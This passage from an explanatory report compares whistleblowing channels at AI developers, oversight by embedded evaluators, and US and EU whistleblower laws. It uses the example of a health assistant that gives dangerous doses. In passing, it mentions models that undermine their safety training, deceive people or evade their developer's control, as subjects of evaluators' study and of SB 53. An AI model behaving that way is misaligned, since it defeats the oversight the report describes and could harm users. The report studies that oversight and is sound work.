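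The evaluator needs only a reasonable belief that the concern deserves attention, and three dangerous answers in 200 easily support that belief. OpenAI prefers staff to discuss safety concerns in the ordinary course of work first, as the evaluator has already tried to do, because resolving them takes a lot of context. Staff can also go at any time to the Compliance team or to the Integrity Line, an anonymous reporting system that Compliance manages. OpenAI introduced the line in April 2024, according to its summary of the policy (OpenAI, 2026). Compliance can use it to ask anonymous reporters questions without learning who they are.

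The next steps depend on what the evaluator alleges. Suppose the company requires executives to see full test results, and the evaluator accuses the lead developer of deliberately withholding them. OpenAI counts intentional breaches of its policies on safe AI development as misconduct, so this report would lead to an investigation:

1. The company aims to acknowledge the report within two business days.
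2. It checks for conflicts of interest and assigns the report to a team, typically from Compliance, Employee Relations or Security.
3. An investigator gathers documents and interviews the people involved.
4. The investigator or the relevant team decides whether anyone broke a law or policy.
5. The investigator discusses the findings with colleagues such as HR, then settles the outcome and any discipline with the appropriate manager.
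6. The reporter normally receives an update within 30 days of the report and hears when the company has resolved the matter.
7. In some cases, including those about retaliation or harassment, the company may contact the reporter again 30 to 45 days after the investigation closes.

The evaluator could instead report that the assistant gives dangerous doses and that a warning is an inadequate safeguard. This would be an AI Safety Concern, which Compliance reviews with subject experts. They try to establish whether the right people made the decision and had enough information. If so, Compliance can end the matter. Otherwise, it may take the concern to senior leaders, the Safety Advisory Group or the board's Safety and Security Committee. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation. Compliance tells the reporter when the review has finished, but the deadlines of two business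 days and 30 days appear only in the misconduct procedure.

Such a review could help the evaluator if the executives saw only a misleading summary. If they read all 200 conversations and still approved the launch, Compliance could close the review without asking whether they were right. The procedure therefore works much better for concerns about process than for concerns about how much risk is acceptable.

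OpenAI has some reason to treat the two kinds of report differently. Compliance officers are not medical experts, and colleagues might become defensive if every technical disagreement led to a formal investigation. But under this policy, a report is investigated more thoroughly if it accuses a colleague. An evaluator who wants someone to gather documents and interview witnesses therefore has an incentive to allege deliberate concealment, even without knowing what the lead developer intended. The company could remove that incentive by investigating the facts behind serious safety concerns without looking for someone to blame.

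Neither procedure suspends a release. If the evaluator reports misconduct seven days before the launch and the update arrives 30 days later, the public will have been using the assistant for 23 days. At 10,000 conversations a day and the failure rate found in the test, the assistant would have given about 3,450 dangerous answers by then.

The evaluator may report to a government agency without telling the company first, and OpenAI promises to protect staff who do so in good faith. Sending the transcripts to a journalist is riskier. OpenAI lists media leaks and other unauthorised disclosures as misconduct, so someone could report the evaluator to the same investigators.

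### What other developers disclose

Anthropic's published policy is narrower than OpenAI's. When the first version appeared in December 2025, AIWI noted that it covered only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy, and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. The Responsible Scaling Policy concerns catastrophic risks, so an Anthropic employee worried about dosage advice would probably have to raise the concern under one of the unpublished policies.

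Anthropic staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside reporting service. In that version of the policy, reports went to the Responsible Scaling Officer, or to Anthropic's president if they concerned the officer's behaviour. The officer and the chief executive also decide whether the company's risk assessments are adequate. Someone who thought the two had approved a weak assessment would therefore be reporting to one of them or to another senior executive. But Anthropic also committed to monitoring how well its staff followed the policy, with internal and external reviews, which AIWI considered a first among leading AI companies.

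Google DeepMind has no public whistleblowing policy, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Google's code of conduct lists ways to raise concerns and forbids retaliation, and the company described its internal rules in answers to the institute's survey.

Meta's code of conduct refers to a whistleblower policy that outsiders cannot obtain. Meta told the institute that it was also developing a procedure for reporting catastrophic dangers and breaches of its AI safety framework. Employees will be able to report anonymously, but every report will eventually reach the Chief AI Officer, the Director of Alignment and Risk and an internal governance group. If the Chief AI Officer also helps decide whether to release a model, the procedure will not be independent of that decision.

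xAI did not answer the 2026 survey. In the previous edition's survey, it told the Future of Life Institute that it had a private policy covering violations of law. Of the other topics on the institute's list, it did not select breaches of its own safety framework or credible dangers that break no rule. Employees could report to a manager, the legal department, HR or a public authority. The policy set no deadlines for a reply. Under such a policy, the health assistant's evaluator might have no valid complaint unless releasing the product was illegal.

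These companies may have better procedures than they disclose, and California's SB 53 now requires large developers to offer certain employees an anonymous channel. But a job applicant or a worried employee's lawyer cannot check an unpublished policy. When AIWI campaigned for companies to publish their policies, one AI company sent it a cease-and-desist letter, AIWI's founder told Transformer.

### How outsiders rate the policies

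The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 items. It took most of them from international standards and the European Union's whistleblowing directive, and added some about AI. A company that disclosed nothing on an item got zero for it. The scores for five companies, based on evidence up to 3 June 2026, were:

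| Part of the policy | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Channels and who can use them | 8 | 8 | 6 | 7 | 3 |
| Protection from retaliation | 7 | 7 | 8 | 6 | 1 |
| Investigation | 3 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 0 |
| Oversight of the system | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| AI safety provisions | 10 | 6 | 9 | 8 | 0 |
| Average | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.6 | 4.7 | 1.0 |

The companies did better at inviting reports than at handling them. Only Google earned points for appeals, scoring five out of ten. No company earned points for measuring how well its system worked or for monitoring retaliation for a year after a case closed. Meta's two points for oversight came entirely from staff training.

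Small differences between the leading companies' scores mean little. The institute gave OpenAI zero for two-way anonymous communication, although OpenAI offers this through the Integrity Line. A full score on this item would raise OpenAI's average to about 5.6, almost level with Anthropic's. The institute also gave OpenAI full marks for promptly acknowledging reports and giving feedback, but OpenAI sets deadlines for these steps only when a report concerns misconduct. A single score for the whole policy hides this difference between misconduct reports and safety concerns, which is the one that matters most to someone with a safety concern.

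Google's average depends heavily on survey answers about rules that outsiders cannot read, and xAI's on answers from the year before. The institute acknowledges that it cannot verify what companies tell it. A separate panel graded governance more broadly, considering policy, company structure and how employers had treated past critics. It gave Anthropic a B, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C-minus, Meta a D-plus and xAI an F. Reviewers thought the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta did not match their policies. They cited Meta's enforcement of an agreement that stopped a former director from criticising the company.

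AIWI compared OpenAI's policy with Transparency International's principles for internal reporting, the EU directive and the institute's data. It judged that the revision significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. AIWI welcomed the larger role for Compliance and the separate category for safety concerns. But it found no appeal process, no clear evidence that Compliance was independent of executives and no binding language that would let employees enforce the company's promises. It also found no commitment to the monthly progress updates that SB 53 requires. The assessment was preliminary and based on the written policy, so OpenAI may do more in practice. AIWI cannot take credit for the improvements, because OpenAI said it was already revising the policy when AIWI sent its comments.

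These ratings are not fully independent. AIWI supported the institute's research on whistleblowing policies, then used the institute's data in its own assessment. The institute also judged safety frameworks with indicators from SaferAI, the nonprofit whose researchers conducted the study by Stelling and colleagues. That study gave low scores to companies' plans for managing dangerous models. Those scores are only indirect evidence about internal reporting channels, because a company could have a strong framework and still ignore an employee who reports a breach of it.

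### Older procedures for dissent

Some American government agencies have had formal procedures for internal dissent for decades. Their records provide some evidence about which features of these procedures change decisions, although the agencies, unlike AI companies, have no shareholders and no product to sell.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, lets employees file a Differing Professional Opinion when they disagree with a technical decision. A panel, usually of three people, studies the case, and the employee can suggest candidates for one seat. The panel reports to a senior manager, who decides and gives reasons in writing, and the employee can appeal to a higher official. This process examines whether the technical decision was right, which an OpenAI safety review does not.

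The process has had mixed results. In the early 1990s Joram Hopenfeld, an NRC engineer, began arguing that cracked tubes in steam generators were more dangerous than the agency assumed. In 2001 an expert advisory committee found merit in some of his points, and the agency added research on them to its plans. His case is good evidence that the procedure can influence an agency's work, but it took about ten years. In 2013 Michael Peck, a former resident inspector at California's Diablo Canyon plant, argued that it should close until its owner had shown that essential equipment could survive earthquakes on nearby faults. The NRC rejected his opinion and, in 2014, his appeal, and the plant kept running throughout. A company planning to launch a product within a week would need a much faster version of this process.

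The State Department created its Dissent Channel in 1971, during the Vietnam War. Diplomats can use it to send a message disagreeing with foreign policy to the department's senior leaders. The Policy Planning Staff manages the channel and normally has to reply in substance within 30 to 60 working days. The rules forbid reprisals, but no independent panel judges whether a dissenting diplomat is right.

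There is little evidence that the State Department's Dissent Channel changes major decisions. In April 1971 American officials in Dhaka used it to condemn their government's silence about killings by the Pakistani army. President Nixon continued to support Pakistan, and Archer Blood, the consul general who had forwarded the message, lost his post. Fifty-one diplomats called for military strikes against the Syrian government in 2016, but President Obama did not order them. In July 2021, a month before Kabul fell, about two dozen staff at the embassy there warned that the Afghan government could collapse quickly. The next day the White House announced evacuation flights for Afghans who had helped American forces, but the warning had come too late to be the main cause.

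The historian Hannah Gurman has argued that the channel served largely to contain dissent and discourage leaks. AI companies could use an internal channel the same way, replying courteously to critics while keeping their objections out of the newspapers. But the Kabul message shows that such a channel can collect accurate warnings, even when leaders make little use of them, and keep a record of them for later investigators.

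After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, NASA gave technical authority to senior engineers and safety officers who are funded and managed separately from the project they check. Anyone who disagrees with a decision can accept it or file a formal dissent. The two sides then write down the facts and their reasons together and present them to the next level of management, and if necessary all the way up to NASA's head, so managers hear the dissenter's own case instead of a summary by the person who overruled them.

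In 2006 NASA's chief engineer and its head of safety both voted against launching the shuttle Discovery because foam might break off its fuel tank. The administrator, Michael Griffin, overruled them. They did not appeal, partly because the crew could shelter on the International Space Station if the shuttle was damaged. Discovery returned safely. Because of their votes, Griffin had to make the decision openly, knowing their reasons for objecting.

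A 2009 case is better evidence that dissent can delay a launch. A valve had cracked on an earlier shuttle flight, and engineers told a readiness review that they did not yet understand the danger. Managers postponed the next launch several times while teams ran more tests, and the shuttle flew about a month late. The engineers raised their concern in the ordinary review and did not need to file a formal dissent. This suggests that the separate line of command and the mandatory review mattered more than the right to appeal.

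The health assistant's company could copy that arrangement with little effort by requiring the evaluator and the lead developer to write a page together on the three failures and attend the meeting where the executives decide. This would not guarantee a delay, but the executives could no longer approve the launch without knowing about the objection.

### Assessors and auditors inside the company

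In autumn 2026, outside experts began working inside two leading AI companies, which gave some employees someone else they might raise concerns with. Six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI models, work at Anthropic with company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. METR can publish its findings without Anthropic's approval, although Anthropic may remove narrow categories of information such as customer data.

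Anthropic lets its staff talk to METR about safety and encourages them to share information as they would with colleagues who work on risks from misaligned AI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. An employee who thinks a risk assessment omits a bad result can therefore point METR to the evidence. METR can also comment publicly on whether Anthropic's redactions were justified, which makes it harder for the company to hide an awkward finding.

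METR is still an assessor rather than a complaints office. The announced terms give it access and a right to publish, but no power to stop a release, and it has no stated duty to reply to an employee who approaches it. Anthropic compared the arrangement to the examiners whom regulators station in large banks, but those regulators can order a bank to change what it does. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) argues that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess. Holding no equity gives METR's staff an advantage over most internal reviewers, whose shares may lose value if a launch is delayed.

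OpenAI's arrangements with its four assessors are more restrictive. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a six-person team that will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine their own safety training or controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well the company's tests detect behaviour such as deception. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

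Not all OpenAI employees can speak freely to these assessors. If someone the company has not approved in advance contacts Apollo's team, the assessors must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). An employee who wanted to keep a concern from management therefore could not discuss it with them in any substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees at all, and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors may ask to speak to other employees and can seek statements from the company about things they learn informally.

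The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praised the choice of assessors but concluded that OpenAI had not kept Sam Altman's promise to give outsiders the same access as employees. However, Apollo secured the right to explain publicly the limits on its work, so readers of its reports can at least allow for what its staff were unable to ask.

None of these assessors would be much help to the health assistant's evaluator. They study whether advanced models deceive people or escape control, and the areas they have announced don't include wrong doses. An ordinary health product needs someone with medical knowledge and authority over the launch.

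Broader arrangements may follow from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that leading AI companies signed in September 2026. UA.News lists the signatories as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. They pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. OpenAI says its four embedded assessors help it meet this commitment, according to ITPro.

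A company's pledge to work with auditors does not by itself entitle employees to take concerns to them. OpenAI said in a statement reported by Boise State Public Radio that no standards yet exist for embedded evaluations. Much therefore depends on the terms each company agrees with its auditors. An auditor who can interview staff in private and trace what happened to a sample of past reports would learn much more than one who checks only whether a reporting channel exists, and who could therefore approve a channel that never changes a decision. The auditor could then tell the board how many safety concerns reached a decision-maker before release. Employees could use the same figure to judge whether the channel was worth using.

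## What the law protects when a developer reports a danger

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that broad confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They argued that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws mainly cover illegal activity, and many of the risks they feared were still legal. They asked AI companies to let employees report concerns anonymously to directors, regulators and independent experts, and to tolerate public warnings if those reports failed. One signatory, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million in OpenAI equity by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, 2026).

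The United States has no single whistleblower law. The federal Whistleblower Protection Act protects government employees who warn of a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety. Workers at private companies depend instead on federal laws about particular kinds of wrongdoing, such as securities fraud, and on state laws, most of which cover only reports of illegal acts. An engineer who reported a dangerous but lawful model in 2024 might therefore have had no legal claim if the company fired them for it.

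### California's SB 53

California partly closed this gap with *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025), which took effect in January 2026. It applies to frontier developers, defined as those that have trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Some duties apply only to large frontier developers, whose annual revenue exceeds $500 million. A person's protection depends on who they are, what they report and whom they tell.

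The law gives its widest protection to covered employees, meaning those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk, injuries after a developer loses control of a model, and thefts of model weights that cause injury or loss of property. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read the definition of a covered employee to include most of a company's information security staff, or only the few people who work on catastrophic risks. Until a court decides, many engineers cannot be sure whether they are covered. The law leaves out the staff of outside evaluators such as METR. It also leaves out contractors, even though developers often hire them for red-teaming.

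Covered employees may report a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, but only if it results from a catastrophic risk. This means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of the following:

- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
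- carry out a cyberattack, or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user

The law excludes risks from information that is already public in a similar form, and a fall in the value of a company's shares does not count as property damage.

The threshold counts serious injuries as well as deaths, so 49 deaths and two serious injuries would pass it. The Institute for Law & AI therefore slightly overstates the problem when it objects that a risk of 49 deaths would be too small to report. The single-incident rule is a larger obstacle, because a model that contributed to hundreds of deaths in separate conversations over a year might never meet the definition. The definition also excludes a cyberattack that a person directs, however much damage it does.

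The researcher who saw a 2% chance of an accident killing 5,000 people could still qualify for protection, since SB 53 sets no minimum probability. But it would depend on how those people might die. The law lists the kinds of danger it covers, and a model escaping its developer's control is one of them. Engineers trusting a model's faulty design for a dam probably is not, even if as many people could die.

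Covered employees may also report breaches of SB 53, and California's general whistleblower law lets other employees do the same. SB 53 bars frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk and requires them to report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days. Large developers must also follow their own safety frameworks. If a framework requires a test before release and managers skip it, an employee can report that without showing that anyone was in danger.

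A covered employee can take a report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager with authority over that employee, or another covered employee with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The list does not include journalists or independent researchers. The Attorney General runs a hotline and may pass reports to legislators, the governor or other agencies, but has no clear mandate to intervene if the company has broken no law, according to the Institute for Law & AI. From 1 January 2027 the Attorney General must publish an annual summary of these reports without identifying who made them.

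Large developers must also give covered employees a way to report dangers anonymously within the company. The person reporting receives monthly updates on the investigation and the company's response. The company must share the reports and its responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, but need not share them with an officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. This schedule would let a board notice if the company repeatedly ignored warnings.

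Under SB 53, a covered employee needs only a good-faith, or sincere, belief to use the anonymous channel, but needs reasonable cause to be protected from retaliation. Reasonable cause means that the facts would lead a reasonable person in the same position to share that belief. The Institute for Law & AI explains that someone with a sincere but poorly supported fear could use the channel correctly and still have no claim under SB 53 if the company identified and punished them.

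Frontier developers must tell covered employees about their rights, either through permanent workplace notices or in writing every year. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, counted this requirement among the law's advances. AIWI found that many staff did not know how to raise a concern, and the requirement should help with that.

Someone who suffers retaliation can sue and recover legal fees if they win. They can also ask for a temporary injunction, a court order that applies while the case continues. When deciding whether to grant one, the court must consider whether the company's conduct would frighten other covered employees into silence. According to FindLaw's text of the law, the company cannot suspend an injunction merely by appealing.

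California's Labor Commissioner can impose a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation for retaliation, a hundredth of the maximum fine for breaking a safety framework. A company with $500 million in annual revenue takes in that much about every ten and a half minutes. Its managers have more reason to fear a lawsuit, which could lead to damages and a court order restricting what they do.

### The general rule and the burden of proof

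California's whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of its Labor Code, covers employees in every industry. It protects those who have reasonable cause to believe their information shows a breach of federal, state or local law and who report it to a government agency, a manager with authority over them, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the breach. It also protects employees who refuse to take part in illegal activity.

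Section 1102.5 can protect AI evaluators even though reporting problems is part of their job. In a 2023 case about a nightclub bartender who had complained of unpaid wages, the California Supreme Court ruled that a report can qualify even when the recipient already knows about the breach. An evaluator would therefore not lose protection just because the lead developer had already read the test results.

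Section 1102.6 sets out how an employee proves retaliation:

1. The employee shows by a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that it is more likely than not, that the report was a contributing factor in the employer's action. It need not have been the only reason or the main one.
2. The employer then has to show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action for legitimate reasons without the report. This standard requires the employer's account to be highly probable.

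Courts disagreed about whether to use the test in section 1102.6 until *Lawson v. PPG Architectural Finishes* (2022). Wallen Lawson sold paint for PPG and said that a supervisor had told him to mix slow-selling paint in the wrong colour so that the company would not have to buy it back from a shop. He reported this to the company's ethics hotline, and PPG later dismissed him, citing poor performance. A federal trial court ruled against him because he had not shown that the company's explanation was a pretext. On appeal, the federal judges asked California's Supreme Court which test applied, and it chose the one in section 1102.6. Employees therefore do not have to prove that the employer's stated reason is false.

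An employer often has two motives for acting against someone who reports a danger. A manager may be annoyed by the report and also have a genuine complaint about the person's work. That complaint could defeat the person's claim under a pretext test, but section 1102.6 requires the employer to show that the complaint alone would have led to the same result. The California Legislature put the same two-step test into SB 53.

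### The dosage errors under California law

Suppose the health assistant's maker is based in California. The company probably isn't a frontier developer, because it adapted another firm's model instead of training one from scratch. Even if it were, dangerous dosage advice would not count as a catastrophic risk under SB 53. The assistant isn't helping anyone build a weapon, committing crimes autonomously or escaping human control, and its mistakes would injure people in many separate incidents. If the evaluator reports only that the doses are dangerous, the law does not protect the evaluator, even if hundreds of users later die from following the advice.

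Protection would therefore depend on section 1102.5, which requires the evaluator to have reasonable cause to suspect a breach of law. If the company advertises the safety test but omits the three failures, the evaluator has good reason to think the advertising is illegally deceptive. Federal law may also treat software that tells patients how much medicine to take as a medical device. Selling a device without the required authorisation would be a breach even if the assistant had never recommended a dangerous dose.

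The lead developer's decision to pass on only a summary of the results would be a weaker basis for a claim. A company rule that executives must see the full results is not a law, so breaking it does not trigger section 1102.5. The claim could be stronger at a large frontier developer, where SB 53 would make it illegal to ignore the rule if it were part of the published safety framework.

Legal protection for the evaluator's report may therefore depend on its wording. The statement "These doses could kill someone" raises a safety concern, but adding that the company's advertisements contradict its own test results identifies a possible offence. The evaluator does not have to be right about the law, but has a much stronger claim if the report explains which rule the company may have broken. An employment lawyer could check that explanation in an hour.

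The evaluator may also worry about being sued for revealing trade secrets. Since 2016, the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has given immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected breach of law. This immunity also offers little to someone who wants to report a danger that is clearly legal.

### New York and Illinois

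New York's general whistleblower law, Labor Law section 740, protects people who report crimes and people who reasonably believe that an employer's activity poses a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. The law was very narrow until the state amended it in 2021. The changes, described in Pospis Law's *Proposed Amendments to New York’s Whistleblower Law Pass Senate and Assembly* (2021), protect employees who reasonably believe a violation occurred, even if none did, and cover reports made as part of an employee's job. The amended law took effect in January 2022 and includes former employees and many independent contractors.

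If the health assistant's maker were in New York, the evaluator would probably have protection even without identifying a broken law. The Institute for Law & AI notes that a danger of significant harm to even one person can qualify there. The three transcripts, with a pharmacist's opinion, would be good evidence of a substantial and specific danger.

But section 740 protects employees less than California's law does in other ways. Employees must usually make a good-faith effort to tell the employer before they go to a public body, with exceptions, including for imminent and serious danger. An employer can also defend itself by showing that it acted on grounds other than the report, and it does not have to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, as it would in California.

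New York's law on advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027. METR (2026) lists whistleblower protections among the things that the RAISE Act and the Californian, Illinois and European laws establish. But the RAISE Act contains none for employees, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53*. Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* described an earlier version that would have protected employees who reported a "substantial risk of critical harm". The omission matters less in New York than it would elsewhere, because section 740 of the state's Labor Law already covers reports of serious dangers.

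Illinois's SB 315, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed in July 2026, creates confidential reporting channels and whistleblower protections for employees who report AI safety concerns, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. It takes effect on the same day as the RAISE Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists stronger internal reporting duties among its differences from the California and New York laws. Since January 2025, Illinois's general Whistleblower Act has also covered good-faith reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. A health company in Illinois could therefore face a claim under that act even if SB 315 did not apply to it.

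### The European Union

The European Union adopted its Whistleblower Directive in 2019 and gave member states until December 2021 to write it into national law. It protects employees, contractors, suppliers' staff, shareholders, volunteers and job applicants, among others, which is a wider group than any of the American laws covers. It also protects colleagues or relatives who could suffer at work because of someone else's report. SB 53 does not protect relatives, which the Institute for Law & AI thinks could discourage reports in the San Francisco area, where both members of a couple often work in AI.

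The EU Whistleblower Directive protects people who report breaches of EU law in listed fields such as product safety, public health and consumer protection. When they report, they must have reasonable grounds to believe that their information is true. If they then suffer harm at work, the court presumes that the employer was retaliating unless the employer proves that it had justified grounds. California's test is harder for employees because they must first show that the report contributed to the employer's action.

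Article 87 of the EU's AI Act extends the EU's Whistleblower Directive to breaches of that Act. Under the Act's timetable, the article has applied since 2 August 2026. Before then, someone who reported a dangerous AI product had protection only if the problem also breached another law that the directive covered. In November 2025, the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, opened an online reporting tool that lets insiders send evidence and answer follow-up questions anonymously. For about eight months, people could therefore use the tool to report breaches of the AI Act before Article 87 protected them.

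European law protects developers who report a breach of the law, and the AI Act widens what counts as a breach. Providers of the most capable models must assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as large-scale harm to public health or safety. A researcher who thinks a company has ignored such a risk can therefore report a possible breach of that duty. If the company has assessed the risk carefully and taken every step the law requires, the researcher is reporting a lawful risk and may have no protection.

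For the health assistant, product and medical rules would probably matter more than the duties on general-purpose models. The evaluator would report to a national regulator instead of the AI Office. Under the directive, they could also go public in some circumstances, such as if the authorities failed to act in time or the public was in imminent danger.

### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) in May 2025 with five co-sponsors, three of them Democrats. The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors nationwide when they report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the Attorney General, any member of Congress, or someone inside the company with authority over them or the problem.

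The bill covers breaches of federal law connected with AI, and security failures that could let someone steal the most advanced systems. It also covers an employer's "failure to appropriately respond" to a substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security. That would include dangers that break no law and fall far below SB 53's threshold. Luskin describes the bill as requiring only good faith in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers*, but the bill's text protects reports of conduct that a person "reasonably believes" to be a violation or security failure, so a sincere but unreasonable belief might not be enough.

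Federal courts have already interpreted the phrase "substantial and specific danger" in cases about government employees. In 2008 a federal appeals court heard the case of Teresa Chambers, who lost her job as head of the US Park Police after telling a newspaper that staff shortages endangered the public. The court said that judges should consider how likely the harm is, how soon it may happen and how serious it would be. A report of the health assistant's errors would be strong on all three factors. The 2% danger would be very serious but unlikely, and a judge might find it too speculative if the researcher could not explain how the accident would happen.

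Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) argue in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, an analysis for AIWI, that the bill's main weakness is the phrase "failure to appropriately respond". They say a whistleblower would have to establish both that a danger existed and that the company's response was inadequate, and that the company could defend itself by pointing to almost any response. In the health assistant case, the company would say that it had responded to the three failures by adding a warning label, and the evaluator would have to explain why a label was not enough. The reasonable-belief wording makes this problem less serious than Gitau and colleagues suggest, because the evaluator could be wrong about the label and still be protected. But nobody knows how courts would interpret "failure to appropriately respond", because no other federal whistleblower law uses the phrase.

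A person who faced retaliation would first complain to the Labor Department and could go to federal court if the department had not decided within 180 days. Someone who won would get their job back, twice their lost pay with interest, and compensation including legal fees. The burden of proof would be the same as in California. Employers could not use contracts to make staff give up these rights or take disputes to private arbitration first.

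Under the bill, an employee must complain to the Labor Department before suing. The bill allows up to six years, and in some cases ten, to sue, but it applies the procedures of an aviation safety law that gives people only 90 days to complain. Unless Congress clarifies the deadlines, an employee who relied on the six-year limit could find that the claim had already expired.

Congress had not passed the bill by early November 2026. In late September Grassley tried to speed it up through unanimous consent, a procedure that any one senator can block, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). In June, Grassley and the Democratic senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The Senate voted 50 to 46 in July to begin debating the defence bill, but the motion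 needed 60 votes, and debate had still not begun by early November, MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* reported. Lawmakers were still arguing over the defence bill's final contents at the start of December, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act will lapse if it has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, but support from both parties should make it easier to reintroduce. In *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Senator Chuck Grassley's office also reported that 22 groups, including the National Whistleblower Center, had endorsed the bill.

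Applied to the health assistant's evaluator, the main laws and the federal bill compare as follows:

| Law | Who can report | Does it cover a lawful danger? | Does it cover the dangerous doses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Mainly covered employees of frontier developers | Only a catastrophic one | No |
| California Labor Code 1102.5 | Employees in any industry | No | Only with a suspected breach of law |
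| New York Labor Law 740 | Employees, former employees and many contractors | Yes, if substantial and specific | Probably |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | Anyone with a work connection to the organisation | No, but the AI Act makes some dangers illegal | Only with a suspected breach of a listed EU law |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (not passed) | Employees and contractors, current or former | Yes, if the employer failed to respond appropriately | Probably |

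### Narrow or broad protection

Supporters of narrow protection can argue that it produces better reports. The people responsible for managing catastrophic risks see the most evidence and are the least likely to mistake a harmless result for a dangerous one. Regulators have few AI experts, and vague or mistaken complaints could take up weeks of their time. Giving more people the right to disclose a company's secrets also creates more possible sources of leaks.

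A broad law could also make it harder to tell whistleblowing from ordinary disagreement. Engineers often argue about whether a product is safe enough to release. If every safety objection counted as a report of danger, a manager might hesitate to dismiss an incompetent engineer who had once objected to a launch. A numerical threshold seems to avoid this problem because both sides would know which concerns count.

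SB 53's threshold gives employees little certainty about whether they are protected. Someone who finds a dangerous capability cannot calculate whether it might injure 40 people or 60. The Institute for Law & AI fears that this uncertainty will keep potential whistleblowers quiet. The threshold also encourages people to wait until a risk becomes larger and clearer, when it may be harder to prevent.

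Narrow definitions of who is protected have left out important witnesses before. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 protected employees of publicly traded companies who reported fraud against shareholders. According to Gitau and colleagues, the Labor Department dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the employee worked for a subsidiary that was not itself publicly traded. Congress extended the law to subsidiaries in 2010, and the Supreme Court ruled in 2014 that it also covered contractors' employees. Outside evaluators of AI models are in a similar position, because they may see a developer misreport their results but do not work for the developer. Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to protect anyone with access to a private AI system under a written agreement.

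The fear of too many reports is more a reason to exclude unsupported claims than to limit who is protected. A reasonable-belief standard already excludes someone who has only a rumour or a vague feeling. It would therefore make sense to protect anyone who has reasonable evidence of a serious danger and reports it confidentially to a regulator, whatever their job title and whether or not the danger is illegal. This would cover the health assistant's evaluator and a contractor who tests models for biological risks.

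The federal bill does not protect public disclosure. Gitau and colleagues propose protecting it when reporting elsewhere has failed or would be futile, or when the danger is imminent and serious. They also want fines for retaliation of up to 1% of a company's worldwide revenue. For a company with $5 billion in revenue, the maximum would be $50 million, compared with California's $10,000 penalty.

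## Retaliation, and how to tell it from ordinary discipline

Whistleblower laws help only people who can show that their employer retaliated, meaning it acted against them because they had raised a concern. Companies also discipline people for reasons unrelated to the concerns they raised, and outsiders may find it hard to tell the difference.

### The four parts of retaliation

Retaliation has four parts, and a claim fails if any of them is missing:

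1. **A protected act.** The person raised a concern, or refused to take part in wrongdoing, in a way that the law or ordinary fairness protects.
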